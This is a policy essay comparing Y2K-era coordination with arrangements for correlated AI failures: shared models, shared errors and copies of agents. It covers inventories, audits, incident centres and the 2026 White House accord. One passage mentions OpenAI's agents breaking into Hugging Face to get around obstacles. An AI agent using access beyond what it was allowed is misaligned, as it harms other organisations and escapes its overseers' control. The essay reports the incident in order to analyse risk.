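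With many firms, independent evaluation can be much better for employers. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, study a market in which applicants also have preferences between firms. An applicant gets a job if at least one firm gives them a high enough score. Suppose a strong applicant has a 20% chance of scoring high enough at each firm and a weak one has a 1% chance. If 25 firms evaluate them independently, the strong applicant has a 99.6% chance of at least one offer and the weak one about 22%. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, the firms hire almost exclusively the best applicants, if extremely large scoring errors are rare enough.

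The results for applicants are less favourable to independence. With a shared algorithm, an applicant who scores high at one firm scores high at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The same number of people go without a job either way, because the number of vacancies is fixed. But a shared algorithm is more likely to leave out strong applicants who happened to get a low score.

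So although a shared model left 75% of applicants without an interview in the job market simulation described earlier, firms that all interview the same people may still fill the same number of jobs. Peng and Garg don't consider whether a shared algorithm spreads racial or social bias.

These hiring models fit products that share an AI model and, less exactly, separately built AI models that make similar errors. They do not cover copies of an agent that take harmful action together, because the firms in them only choose whom to hire.

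### Can providers and customers solve this themselves?

AI providers have good reasons to prevent failures. If a model goes down, its provider loses revenue and perhaps customers. The provider also has more to lose than any one customer, because the failure affects them all. For outages, providers are in a similar position to the owners of systems with the Y2K bug.

The same incentive does much less to reduce the losses in the hiring model. Every customer can see that the algorithm ranks applicants better than its own staff, so none has a reason to complain. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that these losses may be hard to notice because nothing breaks down. A provider could give each customer an independent ranking of equal accuracy, but it would first have to know that its customers were losing out.

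Customers can also protect themselves by keeping a second model ready. This works well if one company's connection fails, but less well if a whole provider goes down and everyone has chosen the same alternative. If 20 large customers plan to move to a provider with spare capacity for five, 15 of them have no backup. A second model also helps less with wrong answers, since it may give the same ones.

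The incentives in Y2K were imperfect too. When some 20,000 of HSBC's card terminals failed in December 1999, shops had to phone for approval of each sale, and queues grew, according to CBS News' *Y2K Credit Card Bug Hits UK*. A bank spokeswoman called the failure minor, but retailers lost sales. As with the Visa terminals, the company that could prevent the fault did not bear all of its cost.

Such spillovers were limited, partly because the largest companies in the main supply chains prioritized their own repairs and their connections with others. Thomas adds that supply chains had more slack than people had expected. The Senate Special Committee later concluded that it had underestimated how much multinational companies influenced preparations in the countries where they operated.

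When these companies repaired their own systems, they mostly helped others too, because they became safer suppliers. In the hiring example, by contrast, the second firm to adopt the algorithm raises its own chance of a suitable hire by 0.025 but lowers its rival's by 0.15. Joint action by copies can harm others in a similar way. A developer benefits from agents that get around obstacles, but when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on another company.

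### Did incentives matter more than the date?

Every organisation faced the same rollover, so the date can't explain why some prepared much better than others. In February 1999, the Senate committee reported that insurance, investment services and banking were furthest ahead, and described all three as heavily regulated. Federal regulators had given 95% of banks and similar institutions satisfactory ratings. By contrast, 64% of hospitals had no plans to test their repairs, and more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing.

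These groups differed in more than regulation. Banks depended heavily on dates, had large budgets and had seen their systems fail early on cards and long-term loans. Many hospitals were short of money. Electric utilities were also heavily regulated, yet only about half had completed their repairs by December 1998. Some small firms may have sensibly done nothing, because they could work by hand until somebody fixed their computers.

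The date better explains when organisations acted, since most began serious work only in the last few years before it. Pressure from auditors also depended on the date. One of the auditors behind the English guidance expected reporting problems to become more likely as the millennium approached, because doubts about a company's survival would become harder to dismiss.

Incentives probably explain more of Y2K's success than the date does, because the date prompted much less work where owners had little to lose or nobody was pressing them. But without the date, many owners would have kept putting the work off.

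For AI, a deadline would therefore help most where organisations already stand to lose from their own failures, as they do when a provider retires a model. It would help less with errors that several models share, because a company can meet a deadline for improving its own model's accuracy while the model still makes the same mistakes as others.

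## Which Y2K coordination methods would still work for AI?

Governments and industry bodies helped organisations with their Y2K repairs by appointing prominent leaders, listing critical systems, publishing technical guidance, forming working groups, tracking progress and watching for incidents. Some of these methods may suit any large technical problem, but others may have worked only because everyone had the same deadline and nobody was trying to undo the repairs.

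While the US government prepared for Y2K, it also began trying to protect power, telecommunications, banking and other essential services from attack. That work used many of the same methods, but it had no end date and faced adversaries, so it is close to a test of whether those methods would work for AI.

### Eight lessons for a problem with no end date

President Clinton launched both efforts in 1998. In February, he created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. In May, he signed a directive known as PDD 63, which told agencies to work with private companies on protecting critical infrastructure. By October 1999, GAO, Congress's auditor, was ready to say what the first effort could teach the second. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) lists eight things that Y2K had already shown to be valuable:

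1. leadership at the highest levels of Congress and the executive branch
2. an understanding of the risks to operations that depend on computers
3. enough technical expertise
4. standard guidance
5. relationships between government and private companies
6. ways to speed up progress and measure it
7. the ability to identify incidents and coordinate a response
8. basic improvements in how agencies manage information technology

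GAO called these lessons preliminary. It also warned that protecting infrastructure, unlike Y2K, would be "an ongoing challenge". Risks and priorities would change over time, so organisations would have to keep repeating their inventories and risk assessments.

Some of the Y2K lessons were already proving hard to apply to security. PDD 63 had created a coordinating group similar to the Y2K council, but GAO found that it was less visible and fewer agencies took part. Agencies sent the White House regular reports on Y2K, but nothing comparable on security. The national plan that PDD 63 required was still unfinished after 15 months.

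Funding was another difference. Congress had provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds for Y2K, which John Koskinen, the council's chairman, said had greatly helped agencies in the last 15 months. He told GAO that security had no known completion date, so agencies should be able to cover it in their ordinary budgets. The chairman of a committee of government technology managers disagreed, saying there would be serious problems without extra funds like those for Y2K. Koskinen was right that agencies can plan for a permanent cost, but it has to compete with the rest of the budget every year, and there is no date on which neglecting it becomes obvious.

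### What lasted after the rollover?

Practical tools, such as system inventories and test plans, lasted best. Koskinen said in GAO's September 2000 review that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. Afterwards, the housing department used its new records of systems and their connections in several other projects, and the State Department expected to reuse its test plans. The agencies reported these examples themselves, and GAO did not check them.

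After 200,000 phone lines failed in New York on 11 September 2001, the city and the phone company Verizon restored service with procedures they had developed for Y2K, according to Nextgov's *Y2K lessons learned* (2002). The New York Stock Exchange used its Y2K test procedures to check its backup for trading. A plan for working without phones is useful whatever cuts them off, so this method didn't depend on a deadline or a known cause. But the article argues for preparation, and nobody knows how long the recovery would have taken without the Y2K plans.

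Industry groups also survived, after a slow start. PDD 63 encouraged each industry to set up a centre where companies could share information about threats. By June 2000, only financial services and telecommunications had one. Two years later there were more than ten (Dacey 2002, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*). Robert Dacey, who directed GAO's work on information security, told Congress that participation still varied, as did the amount of information companies shared with the government.

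Of the Y2K coordination methods, central leadership weakened most afterwards. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) reports that the council stayed open to watch for problems on leap day, then closed in spring 2000. That September, GAO found that no one had led the government's other technology work with the same focus. By 2002, at least 50 organisations were involved in national or multi-agency efforts to protect infrastructure from computer attacks. PDD 63 had set up an office to pull the national plan together, but only about half of the organisations that made policy told GAO that they coordinated with it. Dacey also reported that all 24 of the largest federal agencies had significant security weaknesses, as they had in 1998 and 2000.

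A working group can quickly spread a repair only after somebody has found it. In RAND's study of Y2K, Mussington concluded that protecting infrastructure would need new research on complex systems that adapt, and that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments might all exploit their weaknesses. OMB similarly told GAO that Y2K had not required long-term research. For AI, the lack of a known repair matters most when separately built models share an error, because researchers don't yet know how to make a model less like the others without harming its abilities.

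### What else was different?

This comparison can't show how much of the trouble came from having no end date and how much from having adversaries, because both differed from Y2K at once. Koskinen did link the difference in funding to the date, though, and the need to keep information about weaknesses secret came from the adversaries.

The timing of the comparison also favours Y2K, because GAO's first criticisms of the infrastructure programme concerned work that was less than 18 months old. Y2K work had looked bad at a similar stage. In May 1997, a year after the first congressional hearing on the problem, OMB reported that only 21% of the main agencies' critical systems were ready. By December 1999, 99.9% were. The infrastructure programme's newness was less of an excuse by 2002, but by then the programme had been through a change of president and the attacks of 2001, and the government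 was planning to move much of the work to a new department.

Success was also measured differently. A system counted as ready for Y2K once it could handle dates correctly, whereas a security audit might find any of many weaknesses. Auditors also looked at more areas each year, so Dacey cautioned that a rise in reported weaknesses did not necessarily mean security was getting worse.

Some of the loss was a choice. The US Air Force made little formal effort to use its Y2K spending to improve its security, according to the National Academies. One person involved thought this was a missed opportunity to "sustain some of the good that we had from Y2K". Another, quoted in the National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), said it would be up to those who had worked on Y2K to carry the lessons forward. That arrangement was fragile because those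 people had other jobs to return to.

PDD 63 called for an initial ability to protect critical infrastructure by the end of 2000 and a stronger one by 2003. But unlike with the Y2K rollover, no system would stop working if the government missed these dates, and in early 2001 its warning centre still lacked the analytical ability that the directive required. The legal deadlines for AI that the European Union postponed in 2026 also weren't tied to a date when systems would fail.

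### Leadership with a single job

Koskinen's council had one representative from each executive department. It oversaw the agencies' work, represented the United States at international meetings, and worked with state governments and private companies. More than 20 chief executives and heads of national public-sector bodies advised it. Congress added pressure by holding over 100 hearings on Y2K in four years. A House subcommittee graded the agencies, and the Department of Energy said the grades had caught its senior managers' attention.

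A fixed date makes this kind of leadership easier to arrange, because a department can lend a senior official to a project that will end in two years. In 2000, GAO suggested that Congress create a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, who could give other technology problems the same attention. OMB opposed the idea, saying that Y2K had been "a finite problem with a fixed deadline" and therefore much simpler than security, and that one of its deputy directors already had the necessary authority.

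GAO said authority wasn't enough. It doubted that the deputy director could do for technology what Koskinen had done for Y2K, because he also handled procurement, regulation and general management. One office that reported to him reviewed about 500 proposed and final rules a year and 3,000 to 5,000 agency requests to collect information.

The same doubt applies to the closest AI counterpart. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super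 Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Clayton has the president's backing, as Koskinen did, but unlike Koskinen he also has another demanding job, as director of national intelligence.

The accord also covers less than the council did. Koskinen was responsible for problems that crossed organisational boundaries, such as data that federal agencies exchanged with the states. A company could keep every promise about its own controls without learning whether its model makes the same mistakes as a rival's. A single leader would help most with these shared errors, because no one developer is responsible for them. When the problem is a shared model or copies of one agent, it is clear which provider or developer should act first.

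### Inventories that show who depends on whom

Y2K inventories became more useful when they covered more than one organisation. OMB identified 43 programmes that the public relied on heavily, such as food stamps and Medicare, and chose a lead agency for each. The lead agency had to find every partner that helped deliver the programme and make sure each had an adequate plan. States ran ten of these programmes, so a federal agency could repair all its own computers and still fail to deliver benefits.

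The Defense Department used "thin line" analysis. For each main mission, staff traced how information passed from one system to the next, then tested those systems together. The department reported 31 major end-to-end tests of this kind, 36 operational evaluations, and 56 large tests of whether systems worked together.

An inventory would still work well for shared-model failures, because it depends on knowing what to look for but not on having a deadline or lacking an adversary. A hospital could trace a patient's referral from the first letter to the appointment and note each step that uses AI, which model it uses and what staff would do without it. The hospital might find that several separate products rely on one provider. As GAO warned about infrastructure, it would have to keep the list up to date, because suppliers can change the model inside a product at any time.

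Some dangers are visible only when several organizations' inventories are combined, even if each inventory is good. For example, many banks may rely on the same backup provider, and only someone who sees all their inventories can ask whether that provider has enough capacity for all of them.

Financial authorities come closest to monitoring how far banks and other firms depend on the same AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has set out ways for them to do this, but said in 2025 that such monitoring was at an early stage. Financial regulators have an advantage because they already supervise the firms and can demand information from them, as they did with First Data in 1999. No single authority can gather the same information across hospitals, shops and software companies.

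The EU's AI Act offers a different route by letting the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information. A provider knows more than anyone about who buys its model directly, though not necessarily about who uses its customers' products. However, the Commission has this power mainly to check whether the provider is complying with the law. To map dependence across the economy, it would have to ask several providers comparable questions and combine their answers.

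Inventories help less with the other types of AI failure. A list of models shows which pairs are worth testing for shared errors, but not what those errors are. An inventory of agent copies would also need to record how many are running, what they can access and who can stop them.

### Technical guidance

GAO wrote four guides on planning a Y2K programme, testing systems, preparing for failures and managing the rollover. OMB adopted them for the federal government, and many other organisations used them too. Because agencies used the same terms, auditors could compare them. A federal purchasing rule also gave the whole executive branch one definition of Y2K compliance. Agencies generally had to buy products that met it or that suppliers could make compliant.

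That definition relied on understanding the cause, so it has no equivalent for a general-purpose AI model. The guide to preparing for failures required much less knowledge, because an organisation can plan how to operate without a particular system before anyone knows why the system might fail. Agencies expected to keep using their Y2K plans for that reason.

AI guidance can make the same division without defining a correct model. For shared-model failures, it can cover how to test a backup, how long staff should be able to work by hand and how to return to an earlier version. For shared errors, it can describe how to measure the mistakes two models share. For copies of an agent, it can recommend limits on what the whole group may do.

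Sharing test questions requires more care for AI than it did for Y2K. Telling everyone to test 29 February 2000 did no harm, because a program that passed could handle the date. If a regulator publishes 1,000 questions that reveal a shared misconception, developers may train their models on those questions. The models could then pass while still making the same mistake when a question is worded slightly differently. The regulator can publish a description of the misconception so that developers know what to correct, but it should keep some of the questions secret.

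The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, is probably the closest equivalent to GAO's guides. Its advice is mainly for individual providers, so it would need a section on comparing models from different providers to deal with shared errors.

### Industry groups and legal protection

The Y2K council set up more than 25 working groups, each for a sector such as electricity or finance. The groups worked with over 250 organisations. Companies at first feared that cooperating with competitors would break antitrust law, and that anything they said about a product could lead to a lawsuit.

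The government dealt with both fears in 1998. The Department of Justice said that competitors did not raise an antitrust problem merely by sharing information to solve Y2K. Congress then passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave companies limited legal protection when they shared what they knew. Several large telephone companies offered to help smaller ones, and leaders of the power industry held regional meetings about faulty chips and how to test for them. The Food and Drug Administration's public website on medical equipment received about 317,000 inquiries in 18 months.

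Companies had the same fears about sharing information on attacks as they had with Y2K, and some new ones. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2000) explains that they worried about antitrust law, liability and public requests for whatever they told the government. They also worried that news of a break-in would hurt their reputation, and that working with the police would mean following costly rules on evidence. Some of what the government knew about threats was classified. In 2002, many people were still urging Congress to pass a law like the one for Y2K.

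Legal protection would therefore be useful for AI, with or without a deadline. A developer that finds a dangerous misconception in its model may suspect that its rivals' models have it too. But warning them would mean admitting to a fault that customers might sue over. A law modelled on the 1998 act could protect the warning without excusing the developer from correcting the fault.

How open the groups can be depends on the failure. Developers can discuss an accidental error with anyone, but they have to limit who hears about an input that attackers could use, much as Project Glasswing limits access to its flaw-finding model.

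The closest permanent counterpart to a Y2K working group is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It gives companies that build models a place to discuss errors and attacks that carry over from one model to another. Most Y2K groups were made up of organisations that used computers. AI needs such user groups too, because a developer may not know that five hospitals have received the same wrong answer from five different products.

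### Progress reports

From May 1997, OMB required the major agencies to report on Y2K every three months and sorted them into three tiers. In the second round, it found that four agencies had made too little progress, 12 were making some progress but still raised concerns, and eight appeared to be on track. Independent checks made the agencies' reports more reliable. The Defense Department's inspector general and the armed services' own auditors issued more than 200 reports on Y2K.

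Y2K progress reports depended on a known date and a well-understood cause. Agencies could count how many of their systems were ready and judge by the date whether that was enough. A report that "90% of our models are safe" would mean very little, because nobody can count the faults that remain. But some of the work can be counted. A regulator could ask a bank what share of its essential AI products have a backup that staff tested in the past six months, or ask a developer how many of its agents operate under limits that apply to the whole group.

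The closest AI counterparts are audits, such as the outside auditor in the White House accord and Illinois's AI audit law. In Y2K, an auditor could examine one organisation at a time and reduce the overall danger, because every repaired system was one fewer that could fail. An auditor who examines one AI developer can likewise check its release process, its ability to undo a bad update and its control over its agents. These checks cover much of the danger from shared models and from copies of an agent, because in both cases one company is in charge.

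Auditing developers separately reveals much less about shared errors. If two developers' models each get 9,800 of the same 10,000 questions right, the audit reports look the same whether the models share four mistakes or all 200.

The remedy would take little extra work if auditors planned for it. They would have to ask every developer's models some of the same questions and record each answer, not just the final score. A regulator could then compare the records and count the mistakes the models shared. Developers wouldn't need to show each other their models or training data, and auditors could keep the questions secret.

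### Incident centres

The US government built an Information Coordination Center for the rollover to gather reports from agencies and industry. It operated around the clock from 30 December 1999 to 3 January 2000, according to Nextgov. Eleven private organisations reported on their own industries, such as electricity and telecommunications.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center did similar work between countries. It grew out of a United Nations meeting in December 1998, where officials from more than 120 countries agreed that someone needed to coordinate their efforts. The UN and the World Bank officially supported the center, but it was never formally part of either, which spared it much delay. It sent bulletins to over 400 people in more than 170 countries about every ten days and helped organise 45 regional conferences. At the rollover, 159 countries reported to it on conditions. It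 planned to close two months later.

In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center gives two main reasons why countries cooperated so well. Y2K threatened all of them, and each depended on others for supplies and services, so repairing its own systems wasn't enough. The Center also says that the fixed deadline made the threat feel serious.

The center also found that national officials had predicted the outcome more accurately than outside experts. It thought this was because the officials knew the systems and would have to answer for the results. That is plausible, but such officials were less reliable afterwards, when 32 countries reported no incidents although the press had found many. An incident centre should ask the people closest to a system and also use other sources. AI providers have weaker reasons for caution than the Y2K officials did, because no known date will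 soon show whether their predictions were right.

A permanent center is much harder to staff than one that is busy for five days. The National Infrastructure Protection Center, which PDD 63 made responsible for warning of attacks, had 13 of the 24 analysts it needed in early 2001. Its top analytical post had been empty for about half of the center's three years. It was supposed to receive studies of eight industries' weaknesses, but the industries and their lead agencies had partly finished three and delivered none. Most of its warnings concerned attacks that had already begun. In 2002, its director told GAO that the center had added staff and two new teams, but that much work remained.

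Warnings spread poorly within the US government when the ILOVEYOU computer virus struck in May 2000. The Customs Service received an alert early in the morning but didn't pass it on to the rest of the Treasury Department. NASA had trouble warning its staff because the virus had disabled its email and it had rarely tested the alternatives. The Defense Department had to phone its parts one by one. To avoid NASA's problem, an AI incident centre that uses an AI product to sort reports or send warnings should make sure the product doesn't depend on a model the centre is watching.

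A centre for AI incidents would be especially useful because a correlated failure can go unnoticed by each organisation it affects. Suppose 100 companies each see an average of two unexplained AI errors a week, and a faulty update then adds one more at each. If errors normally occur at random, a company sees three or more in about 32% of ordinary weeks, so it has little reason to suspect the update. A centre that receives all the reports would see between 170 and 230 errors in most weeks, so a week with 300 would stand out immediately.

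Reporting incidents to a central body works for shared errors as well as shared models, if companies describe incidents in the same way and say which model they were using. It is less useful for agents that act quickly, because they may finish before anyone files a report. The centre would then need a way to directly contact whoever can switch the agents off.

Two existing arrangements cover part of this. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Each report comes from a single provider, but officials could look for patterns across them. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) describes the second arrangement, a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, which the US government announced that month. If copies of an agent from one country attacked systems in the other,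 a quick explanation could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the channel links only two governments, and because they are rivals in AI, each may hesitate to reveal a weakness to the other, a problem the Y2K coordinators hardly had.

### Which AI arrangements look across companies?

The table sets each Y2K method beside its closest AI counterpart at the end of 2026.

| Y2K method | Features it relied on most | Closest AI counterpart | Does the counterpart address correlated failure? |
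|---|---|---|---|
| President's Council | Fixed date | White House accord and Super Intelligence Force | Not directly; the accord concerns each company's own controls |
| Inventories of critical systems | Known cause | Financial authorities' monitoring of shared AI suppliers; EU information requests | The financial monitoring does, for shared models; EU requests go to one provider at a time |
| Shared technical guidance | Known cause | EU code of practice | Mostly one provider at a time |
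| Industry working groups | No adversary | Frontier Model Forum | Partly; developers can compare problems, but most users are absent |
| Progress reports | Fixed date and known cause | Illinois's audit law; the accord's outside auditor | One developer at a time |
| Incident centres | Fixed date | EU incident reports; US–China channel | Only if officials combine the reports; the channel covers two countries |

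Only the financial monitoring is designed to find dependence that many organisations share, and it covers a single industry. The other arrangements can still help, because a careful audit of one provider can prevent a correlated failure among the thousands of products it serves. The largest gap is in shared errors, since every developer can meet its own obligations while the same mistake remains in all their models.

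A regulator could close some of that gap without new powers over how companies build AI. Banks already list their suppliers, auditors test models and providers report incidents. If all three had to record the model's name and version, and the regulator could combine the records, it could see which organisations would fail together. OMB took a similar step in March 1999, when it made lead agencies check on every partner in programmes such as food stamps, not just their own computers.
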